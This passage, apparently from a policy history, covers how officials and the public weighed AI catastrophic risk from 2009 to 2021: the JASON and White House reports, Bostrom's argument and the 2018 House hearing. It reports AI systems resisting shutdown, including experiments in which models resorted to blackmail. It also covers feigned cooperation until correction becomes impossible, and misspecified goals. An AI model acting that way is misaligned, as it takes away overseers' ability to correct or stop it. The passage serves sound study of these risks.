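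The link between watching films and opposing the weapons is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two halves of the sample. Young and Carpenter assigned the reminder at random, but people chose for themselves whether to watch science fiction, and those who distrust military technology may simply enjoy such films. The survey could also have missed a small general effect of the reminder. With 500 people in each half, sampling error on a yes-or-no question is about 6 percentage points either way, so a change of 3 points could easily have gone undetected. Reading a list of titles is also much less exposure than watching a film, and almost every American adult already knew the idea of the Terminator before the survey began. The experiment is good evidence that campaign slogans did not create most of the public's opposition, but not that decades of films had no influence.

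A government that says it needs autonomous weapons may change more minds than a film does. Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon's policy on these weapons, found that public support for them rose when survey questions presented them as more necessary. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), he wrote that he and Carpenter agreed about most of his results but differed over survey methods.

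### What the British public made of eight stories

For *Scary Robots*, a 2019 paper, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain. They asked how familiar, likely and worrying people found four common hopes about AI and four matching fears. One hope was that machines would make life easier by doing people's work, and the matching fear was that people would become unnecessary. Another hope was that AI would give people power over their enemies, and the matching fear was that the machines would rise up.

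Respondents were most familiar with ideas about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than people. Of the eight ideas, only the hopes of an easier life and a longer one aroused more excitement than concern, and even the other two hopes worried people more than they attracted them. When Cave and his colleagues asked respondents what AI was, 42 per cent gave a plausible definition and 25 per cent said it meant robots. Many felt that they had no say in AI's development, because companies or governments held the power or because they thought technology would take its own course.

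The survey measured reactions to familiar ideas, not where people had learned them. Someone worried about an uprising might have got the idea from *The Terminator*, a newspaper or a computer scientist. The 25 per cent figure does support the complaint that films tend to give AI a body because they need something to photograph. A voter who thinks AI means robots has little reason to worry about software that advises a general.

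Neither the British survey nor the American experiment tested ministers, generals or legislators, so evidence about fiction's influence on them still has to come from particular cases. Officials have advisers and may read more carefully than other people, but there are so few of them that one film can matter, as Reagan's staff discovered.

### Does fiction help or distort?

Part of the case for using fiction is psychological. *Learning From Fiction* (2009), a review of psychological research, argues that stories can change people's beliefs about which developments are likely and how much weight to give their risks. Few people can keep a remote danger in mind as a probability. They find it easier to remember something happening to a person in a particular place, which is why threatcasting starts with such a scene. Stories also give people without technical training something to discuss with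 those who have it.

Fiction's influence is also criticised, because a story can teach a false belief as easily as a true one. In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* with Cambridge researchers, including Cave and Dihal. It accepted that stories can inspire researchers and help the public think about consequences, but found that English-language stories tended towards extremes of hope or fear and relied heavily on humanlike machines. It warned that false fears could draw public debate and regulation away from the questions AI actually raised.

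Fiction can mislead officials into dismissing a serious argument because it sounds like a film, as the National Research Council's reviewers came close to doing in 2006, or into adopting an exaggerated version of it. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, worries about exaggeration. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he calls the existential danger from AI nonsense and compares it with earlier predictions of famine and overpopulation that proved wrong. He blames a long series of films, from *The Day the Earth Stood Still* to *Dr. Strangelove*, for spreading the idea that uncontrolled science threatens humanity, and he fears that laws written in response will make people poorer.

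Lewis is right that frightening stories attract attention and that frightened people can write bad laws. But his examples weaken the rest of his case, because several of those films were about nuclear war, which he says could have destroyed whole societies, so their audiences had reason to be afraid. The failure of a famine forecast also does not show whether a machine with a misspecified goal can be stopped.

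While the ministry was paying authors to imagine disasters, French officers could also read *Démythifier l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2025), a study from the army's own research centre, the Centre d'études stratégiques Terre. It argues that futuristic images and apocalyptic tales conceal a more sober reality in which AI is a set of algorithms made by people. The study is not an official position. Its description of AI is correct but not very reassuring, since Wiener's war-game machine was also a set of instructions made by people.

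Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for exaggeration in academic work on AI and existential risk. They searched two large databases in September 2024, found 233 entries, and read the 81 peer-reviewed papers that remained after they removed duplicates and unsuitable papers. Many of the claims were bold and poorly supported. A considerable proportion of the papers connected loss of control with consciousness, sentience or similar mental states, and one supposed that AI would develop motives as it became aware of "its own mortality". The idea behind *R.U.R.*, that machines become conscious and then rebel, therefore appeared in scholarly journals as well as in films.

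Bareis and colleagues argue that such ideas have begun to shape policy and to draw attention away from present harms, such as the power of large technology companies and the use of AI in policing vulnerable groups. Their evidence about the quality of the papers is stronger than their evidence of this influence. They point out that politicians have repeated warnings of extinction and that California's legislature passed a safety bill, which the governor vetoed. But a politician may repeat a warning because a scientist gave it, and governments can regulate present harms alongside larger ones. Bareis and colleagues also reviewed only peer-reviewed articles, which left out the preprints and laboratory reports where much technical work on misspecified goals appears.

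Science-fiction writers disagree about what AI stories teach. Ted Chiang, who wrote the story behind the film *Arrival*, told Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, that he did not find the extinction argument plausible "in the slightest". He thinks people in Silicon Valley imagine that AI will crush its rivals because start-ups behave that way. This is a good account of why the idea appeals to some people, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. In the same article, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio replies that a machine can be dangerous without being self-aware, and cites experiments in which AI systems resorted to blackmail to avoid being turned off.

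An essay in World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI* (2023) argues that stories about dangerous machines do far more to make the future look exciting than to warn readers against it. Its example is the "metaverse", the immersive digital world that Mark Zuckerberg spent billions of dollars trying to build, although the 1992 novel that introduced it describes a place where few readers would want to live. The Pentagon's Steven Squires had likewise found encouragement in Asimov.

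Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence in people and machines, described to Stone a more direct way for fiction to do harm. AI systems learn from enormous quantities of human writing, including a century of stories about rogue machines. She thinks the systems sometimes misbehave in experiments partly because they imitate those machines when the situation fits. She pointed out that it would make little difference to anyone harmed whether the machine really felt threatened or was only imitating HAL. The cause would matter to engineers, because if the stories are responsible, they could try removing them from the training material, but that would not stop a machine like the supply computer from resisting shutdown.

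## The White House and JASON reports of 2016 and 2017

Armed forces hired novelists to imagine future disasters, but the US government asked scientists whether intelligent machines might cause one. A White House committee published its view of superintelligence in October 2016, and three months later JASON gave the Pentagon its own. Both advised officials not to worry yet. A panel of leading AI researchers had reached much the same view in 2009.

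### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers. He set up a panel of 25 researchers, including himself and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. Under its terms of reference, which AAAI still publishes, the panel had to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". The terms cited Good, Vinge, Asimov and popular films, so the panel knew the origins of these concerns.

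After months of discussion by email and telephone, members of the AAAI panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of altering genes, when their field was moving so fast that they had halted some experiments. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, explained that AI was not advancing as fast, and that researchers openly called its progress somewhat disappointing. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were.

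The panel still wanted more research on how to understand and verify everything a complex system might do. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that researchers could estimate how likely one was. This is hard to reconcile with the plan to reassure the public. If nobody had defined the event well enough to estimate its likelihood, the panel could doubt it on general grounds but had little basis for confidence.

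Members were more willing to prepare for deliberate misuse. They imagined malicious software that would study people and organisations for a long time and then secretly do something damaging. They knew of no such attack, but recommended researching defences before evidence of one appeared.

### Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, set out the case for worry much more fully in *Superintelligence* (2014). Its core is as follows:

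1. Machines may one day far surpass people at nearly everything, including the design of machines, and the last part of the rise could be quick.
2. A machine's intelligence does not settle its goals. A superintelligence could devote itself to making paper clips.
3. Whatever its goal, a machine is more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on, keeps the same goal and acquires more resources. It therefore has a reason to resist correction and to take things that people need.
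4. If its makers have given it the wrong goal, they may find out only when it is too powerful to stop.

The third step gives a reason why a more intelligent machine would use its advantage against people, a question that Turing, Vinge and Congressman Sherman had left open. The imaginary supply computer that blocks its own shutdown is a small example of the same reasoning.

Bostrom also argued that good behaviour in tests might prove little. A machine that understood its position could cooperate while it was weak, to avoid being corrected, and stop cooperating once its makers could no longer correct it.

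The argument is weakest at the first two steps. Nobody knew whether machine intelligence would rise quickly, and a slow rise would give people time to correct mistakes. The second step shows that a very intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, but not that the methods engineers use would produce one. Bostrom also gave no confident date, so an official could accept all four steps and still think the matter could wait.

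### What people told the White House

The White House's science office announced a series of workshops on AI in May 2016, including one on safety and control, and asked the public for comments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that had long warned about superintelligence, reprinted extracts from the replies in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Given MIRI's views, its selection is probably not typical of the replies, but it includes plenty of sceptics.

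The US Chamber of Commerce told the White House that fears of rogue AI assume machines can acquire "a will and consciousness". This is a fair objection to *R.U.R.*, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on machines having either. The Niskanen Center, a Washington research institute, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". It also argued, more convincingly, that nobody could quantify the risk, so officials should not talk as if it were known.

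The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, thought that superintelligence was decades away and might never come. It warned that people who overestimated AI could use it carelessly where it did not work. On this view, talk of superhuman machines could cause accidents, because a general who overestimates a program will check it less.

AAAI reported in its submission that most AI researchers doubted Bostrom's picture, and that successes such as AlphaGo, which had beaten a champion at the board game Go that year, had given people a false idea of what machines could do. But it called research on safer AI urgent, arguing that machines could make decisions faster and on a larger scale than people could monitor. Wiener had made the same point about speed in 1960. In one of the boldest proposals submitted, AAAI said the government should consider whether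 to limit the speed and scale of such decisions in some settings.

Other respondents wanted the government to prepare early. Bostrom's institute proposed four research topics that it considered ready to start:

- how to supervise a system when people can check only a little of its work
- how to remove a system's incentive to resist being interrupted
- how to stop a system from earning its reward in a way its designers did not intend
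- how to let a system learn what people want when they have not spelled it out

Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory, argued that public money could help researchers deal with such problems before they caused serious harm. A respondent from Boeing, a major defence contractor, wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Alex Kozak of X, a Google offshoot, did not mention extinction in the extract but endorsed research on a cleaning robot that might cover up a mess instead of removing it. The White House therefore had a concrete account of how a misspecified goal causes trouble, partly from companies that wanted to sell AI.

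### The committee's conclusion and President Obama's

The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, written by a committee of officials, in October. The report described Good's intelligence explosion correctly and acknowledged that in the worst case humans might end up "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It concluded that these concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

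The committee gave two reasons. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It also argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. In its view, officials would learn to handle extreme risks by dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems they already had, while paying for some research on longer-term ones.

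The first reason fits poorly with a survey the committee cited. Half of the AI researchers surveyed thought there was at least an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. Anyone who gives even odds by 2040 should normally allow some chance of an earlier date. If the probability rose steadily from zero in 2016 to 50 per cent in 2040, it would reach about 29 per cent by 2030. The committee rightly called such forecasts highly uncertain, but that means human-level AI could arrive earlier than forecast as well as later.

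The argument about identical policies is stronger. An agency that learns to test the software in a driverless car gains skills it could use on a more capable machine, and taxpayers benefit even if that machine is never built. But some preparations make sense only if the danger is real. A government worried about superintelligence would want to know which laboratories were close to building it, who could order them to stop, and what it would do if a rival country carried on. It would not learn any of this from work on privacy or car safety.

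The committee did support some early work. A research plan that the White House issued alongside the report named safety and security as one of its strategies. It mentioned systems that might rewrite their own software, and called for research on confining them and on checking that they still pursued their designers' goals. The plan suggests that officials understood much more than the report's short passage about extinction implies. But it listed research topics without funding them, and the administration had only three months left in office.

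President Barack Obama said in a *Wired* interview that month that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. One of his examples was a program whose only job was to get nuclear codes and launch missiles. He said there would be a problem if it taught itself and was good at its job. He was talking about what an attacker might do, but he saw that a program with one narrow task could be catastrophic without general intelligence.

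On superintelligence, Obama saw "some prudence" in choosing benchmarks that would show when general intelligence was approaching. If it took three or five decades, he said, future generations could see it coming and work out what to do. That plan is sensible if the signs are clear and leave enough time to act. But if researchers need 15 years to learn how to control such a machine, and the first clear sign appears five years before someone builds it, a government that waits for the sign will start ten years too late.

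His staff had asked researchers what the signs might be. In the extracts MIRI reprints, the researchers named success at broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that can do all the ordinary cleaning in a house; a single method that could do the work of several; and progress on "transfer learning", applying what a system learned in one task to a new one. Nobody in the extracts says what the government should do if any of these happened.

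Obama had heard the warning and took it seriously enough to want someone to keep watch, and his administration acted on it by holding workshops and publishing plans. He only partly explained the danger, because he did not say in these remarks why a superintelligent machine would harm people, but his missile example is better than most politicians' accounts of dangerous AI.

### What JASON told the Pentagon

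The Pentagon's research and engineering office asked JASON to review AI and its uses for defence. JASON delivered its study in January 2017, and the Federation of American Scientists, which follows science and security policy, described it publicly that month. JASON concluded that AI would be part of most future military systems and that the Pentagon should keep funding basic research.

JASON distinguished AI, which performs particular tasks, from AGI, which seeks general abilities and which it associated with machines having long-term goals and purposes of their own. It similarly distinguished the autonomy of a person, who has free will, from that of a missile-defence computer, which automatically follows a possibly complicated set of rules in response to its sensors. JASON wrote that existing weapons were "not even a small step" towards the human kind of autonomy, and complained that the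 phrase "autonomous weapons", which the Pentagon had used in its 2012 directive, could add to public confusion.

The distinction helps correct the idea that a drone will rebel because it can fly itself. But an automatic machine can still take steps that nobody foresaw, as Wiener's war-game machine did. A chess program has no will, yet it always blocks an attack on its king because it must do so to win.

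The Verge Today's *Scientists advising the US military say fears of an AI existential threat* quotes JASON as saying that, to most computer scientists, the claimed existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed". JASON cited the entrepreneur Elon Musk's remark that AI was "our biggest existential threat" as an example. It argued that such fears came from predictions about AGI, a small part of the field and not the one advancing fastest. ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity* reports that JASON saw "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI to match the one in AI.

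This was a good guide to where the Pentagon should put its research money that year, but it was a weak reply to Bostrom, who had not claimed that AGI was advancing quickly in 2017. What researchers are working on now is weak evidence of what they will be able to build in 20 years. JASON partly acknowledged this problem when it observed that successes in AI kept shifting the boundary between existing AI and the AGI that people hoped for.

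JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* calls for the Pentagon to have a "modest" AGI portfolio and a knowledgeable group inside the department to follow the fastest-moving areas of AI. JASON preferred to spend on machines that would help people do their jobs.

JASON had also seen only part of the evidence. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* quotes JASON as saying that its briefings were all unclassified and came largely from academics. Steven Aftergood, who had reported the study for the Federation of American Scientists, told Motherboard that JASON's reports do not set policy but are "often influential". A Pentagon spokesperson said the department reads all of them and considers them carefully when deciding what research to fund.

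Motherboard's article gave drones "seen by the public as killer robots" as an example of an existential threat. Campaigners feared such drones for other reasons, so a reader could easily have thought that JASON had dismissed their concerns too. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, distinguished the two issues. He agreed with JASON that an existential threat was unlikely in the near term, but said that a treaty on autonomous weapons was crucial.

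### The failures JASON could not explain

The most worrying part of JASON's study was about deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple calculations and were behind the AI revolution JASON admired. JASON called their workings "almost unknowably intricate" and said they could fail in ways for which there was "very little human intuition".

With ordinary software, engineers can state a requirement, such as that a missile must never arm itself on the ground, and check the program against it. JASON was not sure that any such method would work for neural networks. It said that AI researchers had not systematically studied qualities such as reliability, ease of repair and resistance to attack, and called this a potential roadblock to military use, especially in weapons that kill.

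A few years earlier, Goodfellow and two colleagues had taken a photograph that a network recognised as a panda and altered it too slightly for a person to notice. The network then identified it as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence.

JASON treated this as an obstacle to buying useful equipment and did not connect it with catastrophe, though the connection is fairly direct. The officers who caught the false alarm of June 1980 could see that the numbers on their screens made no sense. A neural network that reported an attack with high confidence would have given them no such clue, and no way to see how it had reached its answer. An enemy could also search for an input that would fool the network, as the altered panda did. A war could start this way without AGI or a machine with goals of its own.

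The same ignorance matters for more capable machines, because engineers who cannot tell what rule a network has learned also cannot be sure what goal it has learned. The agent that ran to the coin's old place looked successful until researchers moved the coin. Discovering the wrong goal that way could be dangerous with a very powerful system. JASON had therefore identified a central problem in controlling advanced AI in the same study in which it called fears about advanced AI uninformed.

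The digital-rights group EFF later warned armed forces in a paper that growing automation of weapons and command systems would risk escalation, and that militaries might build vulnerable systems they would regret for decades.

### Allen and Chan's study for the intelligence agencies

Another part of the US government received different advice within six months. In July 2017 Greg Allen and Taniel Chan completed a 132-page study at Harvard's Belfer Center for the director of IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies. The Washington Times (2017) quotes their judgement that "speculative but plausible hypotheses" suggested general AI, and especially superintelligence, might threaten humanity's existence.

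Nothing had happened since January to settle the matter. Allen and Chan reached a different view from JASON mainly because they asked a different question. JASON had looked at what AI researchers were doing, while Allen and Chan, in the Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, asked what governments could learn from nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology, which had all transformed warfare. They proposed three goals for American policy: keeping the country's technological lead, supporting peaceful uses, and "mitigating catastrophic risk".

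History is useful here because it includes technologies that looked remote until they suddenly worked. But all four of their cases turned out to be important. They left out technologies that frightened people and came to little, such as the self-copying machines Congress worried about in 2003. Looking only at successes makes any new technology seem more likely to change the world.

Their first and third goals can also conflict, since a country racing to keep its lead has less time to test what it builds. Allen and Chan tried to pursue both. They recommended that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies set up AI safety organisations, and that DARPA fund research on systems that fail safely.

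Journalists mostly ignored that advice. The Washington Times listed robot assassins, driverless car bombs and swarms of exploding drones. Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change* (2017) stressed the need for war games and more military investment in AI. An official who relied on the coverage would have read that the United States should build these machines faster, and might have missed that a government-sponsored study had called the danger to humanity plausible.

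### Was it reasonable to discount the danger in 2017?

Officials had good grounds for discounting the risk of catastrophe. Experts had been predicting human-level machines since the 1950s and had repeatedly been wrong about when they would arrive. AlphaGo played Go extremely well but could not hold a conversation or drive a car, and nobody had a proven way to turn such a program into a general one. The main professional societies advised calm. Even Tegmark, whose institute was set up partly out of concern about AI, did not expect an existential threat soon.

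It was also hard to know what to do. Legislators writing a law in 2017 to control superintelligence would have had to guess how someone would build it, much as Congress guessed in the 2003 act that nanotechnology would be involved. A bad guess could have wasted money, slowed useful medical research or left officials falsely believing they had solved the problem. Meanwhile, hackers were already breaking into computer systems. The White House's plan to start with existing problems had the great advantage that officials could tell whether it was working.

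There was a case for preparing even if disaster was unlikely. Suppose an official in 2017 gave AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years and, if it arrived, a 10 per cent chance that people would lose control of it and everyone on Earth would die. That makes a 1 per cent chance of killing about 7.5 billion people, or 75 million deaths on average, and governments spend heavily to prevent smaller losses.

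Sceptics can reply that the two figures are invented, and that the same arithmetic would justify spending on any disaster a novelist can describe. This objection is serious, because a large imagined loss should not justify spending when nobody can explain how it would happen. But by 2017 Bostrom had explained how an AI catastrophe could happen, laboratories had small examples of misspecified goals, and half the researchers in the White House's survey gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. These facts do not prove that the chance of catastrophe was 1 per cent, but they make zero hard to defend.

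They also support only a fairly modest programme. Many of the proposals before the White House were for research that would have been useful even if superintelligence never came, and a small permanent staff could have tracked the signs of general AI for much less than the price of one fighter aircraft. Years later, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* similarly recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent dangers, but calls it crucial that policymakers understand the existential one.

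Given the evidence in 2017, officials could reasonably have refused to pass laws about superintelligence or to rank it alongside hacking as a threat. But JASON's use of the word "uninformed" went further than the evidence justified, because it discouraged officials from learning about a danger that JASON's own findings on neural networks made more credible.

### The forecasts as they look in 2026

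JASON's remark about AGI soon became dated. In June 2017, five months after the study, researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT and similar systems. The White House committee had written that attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow AI had "made little headway". Within a few years, programs trained mainly to predict the next word could also translate, summarise and write software.

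Two of the three signs that researchers had named in 2016 had therefore largely appeared. One method was doing work that had once needed several, and systems were applying what they had learned to new tasks. The third sign, an all-purpose cleaning robot, had not appeared. Nobody had decided what to do when a sign appeared, so Obama's plan to see general AI coming was incomplete. In September 2025, participants at a forum in the US Capitol were still discussing which warning signs to look for, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026).

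The White House's main forecast, that AGI was at least decades away, has not clearly failed, since only one decade has passed and people still disagree about what would count as AGI. The committee's confidence looks harder to defend than the date it gave, because it expected progress to stay slow and progress soon sped up.

JASON did better on vehicles. It expected military self-driving to need at least another decade of difficult work, and that decade is nearly over. Companies run driverless taxis in several American cities, but on familiar streets and not in combat. The AAAI panel of 2009 was right about misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model to carry out much of a spying campaign.

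The appeal to what most computer scientists thought is now much harder to make. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that treated extinction from AI as a global priority (Michigan Public, *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed*, 2023). Two months later more than 1,370 people signed a letter against "A.I. doom" (Fortune, 2023). Lists of signatures are not surveys, so neither shows what the typical researcher believes, but together they show that informed people were on both sides. AAAI also changed its emphasis. Its 2009 panel wanted to reassure the public, but its 2025 report on the future of the field included a chapter on AGI (AAAI, 2025), and Horvitz took part in a public discussion of the subject (AIhub, *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research*, 2025).

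Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic warned publicly in September 2026 that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". He argued that the market, industry cooperation and contact with government could reduce the harm. His conclusion was close to JASON's, but those he contradicted now included researchers at a leading AI company.

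JASON's finding about verification has held up best. Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, a reposted magazine article, describes a $25 million Pentagon programme to find out whether "mathematical guarantees" of AI's reliability are possible in various military situations. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was hurrying to adopt AI programs that, according to the article, nobody fully understood.

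## Congress, the US commission on AI and the British strategy, 2018 to 2021

In July 2017, Elon Musk urged American state governors to take the risk of an AI catastrophe very seriously, six months after JASON had advised the Pentagon not to worry about it. Over the next four years, a House committee, the British government and a commission created by Congress all discussed AGI in official documents, but they gave much more attention to keeping ahead of other countries.

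### Musk and the governors

Musk spoke to the National Governors Association in Rhode Island on 15 July. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) reports that he claimed access to the most advanced AI and said people should be really concerned. *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement* (Higgins) says Musk warned that AI threatened every human job and could even start a war. In his example, an AI told to increase the value of a share portfolio might buy shares in arms makers and then provoke a conflict with false information. The example clearly illustrated a misspecified goal, but Musk did not explain how a trading program would gain such abilities.

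Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada grinned as he asked whether robots would take everyone's jobs, according to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*. Governor John Hickenlooper of Colorado told a reporter that he had thought about Musk's warning more than anything else he heard that weekend, and WPSU (2017) reported that he was looking into how states could respond. Governor Doug Ducey of Arizona, who had been cutting regulations, was surprised that Musk wanted new ones before anyone knew what they were dealing with.

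Musk replied that a regulator should begin by learning about the technology. That is a good answer, since officials who wait to understand AI before acting need somebody whose job is to understand it. But Ducey also had reason to be careful, because the governors could not check what Musk had seen, and within weeks another technology founder, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, had criticised Musk's warning (Fortune, 2017).

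In August 2018 California's legislature passed a nonbinding resolution endorsing a set of principles, which Musk had signed, that called for planning against catastrophic risks from AI.

### What Greg Brockman told the House

On 26 June 2018 two subcommittees of the House science committee held a hearing on AI. The committee had heard Congressman Sherman's questions about superhuman intelligence in 2003. Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican who chaired one of the subcommittees, quoted Musk's warning about "the existence of human civilization" and asked whether people might one day lose control of their machines. "As farfetched as that sounds", she said, scientists were discussing it. She had already said that AGI was decades away, and she added that her constituents were more concerned about privacy, cybersecurity and jobs.

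Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, disagreed about the date. His argument was about computing power:

1. Since 2012 the computing used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months, a total increase of 300,000 times. At the usual rate of improvement in computer chips, it would have grown only 12 times.
2. Companies could keep up this pace for another five years with proven kinds of hardware.
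3. Neural networks had become able to do more and more as they ran on faster computers.
4. Nobody knew whether this growth, together with better methods, would be enough to produce AGI, so "we can't confidently rule it out".

The second step proved too optimistic. Five more years at that pace would have multiplied computing by more than 100,000 again, but actual growth, though fast, was much slower. Brockman's conclusion still holds because he claimed only that it was unwise to predict confidently either that AGI was coming soon or that it was not.

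Tim Persons, chief scientist at the GAO, Congress's auditor, thought AGI was unlikely for decades, if it ever came. He relied on a GAO meeting of 21 experts in July 2017. He also argued that human intelligence is hard to copy when nobody has properly defined it. The lack of a definition is a reason for doubt, but it also makes it hard to say how far away AGI is.

Brockman also mentioned that a recent OpenAI network had learned by reading 7,000 books. This was the first GPT, a direct ancestor of ChatGPT. No member asked about it. They could hardly have guessed its importance from a single sentence, and in 2018 the program interested mainly specialists.

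Brockman said that the main danger of AGI was very rapid change, which might come from machines "pursuing goals that are mis-specified by their operator", from people who took over other people's systems, or from an economy that grew for its own sake. In his written testimony, printed in the hearing record, he added that nobody knew how hard it would be to make an AGI act on its operators' values. He also warned that a military arms race would press countries to use an AGI before checking that it was safe. In its charter, OpenAI promised to help a careful rival that was close to AGI instead of racing it.

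He asked Congress mainly to measure progress in AI, so that officials could plan from forecasts instead of intuition. He also wanted governments to compare their measurements, which would give officials in different countries a practical reason to talk. He did not think the United States needed a new agency for this.

The third witness, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, stressed how much AI still lacked. She wrote that a program in her laboratory had described a picture as a man riding a horse without noticing that both were statues. She wanted AI to help people such as nurses instead of replacing them. She said her "doomsday scenario" would be if the field's leaders still lacked diversity in 20 years.

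### What the members asked

Twelve members asked 31 questions at the hearing. This total counts each new request for information once and excludes jokes, courtesies, follow-ups on the same point and questions members promised to send later. The table lists each question under its main subject.

| Main subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Jobs, skills and education | 8 |
| Rivalry with other countries, including espionage and military uses of space | 4 |
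| Ethics and diversity | 4 |
| Research, and cooperation between universities, companies and government | 3 |
| Crime, hacking and other misuse | 3 |
| How government should organise itself and measure progress | 3 |
| The timing and definition of AGI | 2 |
| Whether to worry about a worst case | 1 |
| Other subjects | 3 |

Counting attacks on infrastructure and the general question about malicious users as catastrophic would raise the second-to-last count from one to three, but jobs would still lead by a wide margin. Dana Rohrabacher, who had complained in 2003 about giving "nuts" a platform, asked which workers the machines would replace.

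Only Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, asked about a worst case. He wanted to know how seriously people should take the "doomsday-like" talk and what to do if the concern was legitimate. Brockman compared AGI with the internet in the 1950s and said the technology might not be "built in a safe way". Persons advised against being led by a "science-fiction-type narrative". Neither witness gave Veasey an example of how a machine might escape control, such as by blocking its own shutdown in order to finish a task, so their answers added little to what he could have read in a newspaper.

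Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist, understood Brockman's evidence best. He had used neural networks in the 1990s and had recently tried a modern one. He told the committee that the methods were not so different but the increase in computing power was "breathtaking". He had stayed up late reading a report on malicious uses of AI that Brockman had cited in his testimony. He then asked whether anyone on the panel believed that Congress had enough technical expertise to deal with such issues.

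Foster wanted Congress to bring back its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science until they stopped funding it in the 1990s. He pointed out that the GAO's expert opinions were already a year old. This was a serious weakness, because the largest training runs had grown about tenfold in that year.

In a written question after the hearing, Neal Dunn of Florida asked how confidently anyone could prevent AIs "that are psychopaths", such as Norman, a program that MIT researchers had deliberately trained on frightening images. Brockman answered that Norman showed how much a system depends on its training data, and was not evidence that such traits arise by themselves. Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University, who had missed the hearing because of illness, called Norman a publicity stunt.

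Dunn also asked whether an algorithm could override its data. Carbonell replied that Isaac Asimov "got it right" with robots that learned from experience but always obeyed three laws. Carbonell was working on neural networks that keep to fixed rules in the same way. In many of Asimov's stories, however, the trouble starts because the robots obey the laws.

In her written questions, Comstock asked what research would best advance AGI, and then how a person or a country might use it in an attack. She treated AGI as a powerful tool that the wrong people might get hold of. She did not ask about the possibility she had raised at the start of the hearing, that people might lose control of it.

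### When the race is the danger

Four of the six opening statements mentioned foreign competition. Lamar Smith, who chaired the full committee, said that by some accounts China was investing $7 billion in AI up to 2030, and quoted President Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world. When Weber asked for a yes or no on whether losing its dominance in AI would put the United States in a really bad position, all three witnesses said yes.

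In his written testimony, however, Brockman had argued that "the more adversarial the climate in which AGI is created", the less likely a good outcome would be. This is compatible with his one-word answer, since a country can be worse off if it loses a race that is dangerous for everyone, but the answer supported going faster. He had told members aloud that OpenAI refused "a race to the bottom on safety", but his warnings about an adversarial climate and a military arms race were only in the written testimony, which they may not have read.

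The case for competing is serious. If China built much better military AI, American promises to be careful would protect nobody, and the United States would have little influence over any rules. But Chinese officials can reason the same way. Suppose each country needs a year to test a new system but expects the other to stop testing after six months. Both will then be tempted to stop after five, even if both would have preferred the full year.

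### The National Security Commission on AI

In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the annual defence law, and asked it how the United States should advance AI for national security. Its *Final Report* lists 15 members, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. His deputy was Robert Work, who had defended machines that protect people from attacks at machine speed. The members also included Eric Horvitz, who had set up the AAAI panel of 2008, and Jason Matheny, who was running IARPA when Allen and Chan wrote their study for him. Some of the commissioners therefore knew the arguments about superintelligence well.

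In its final report of March 2021, the US commission said little about AGI. It thought more general AI could bring sudden leaps in ability and new risks, and advised the government to monitor progress and keep such systems aligned with American goals and values. This was more open-minded than JASON's view in 2017. But the commission did not explain in this passage how a system might come to pursue other goals, or what the government should do if monitoring revealed a leap.

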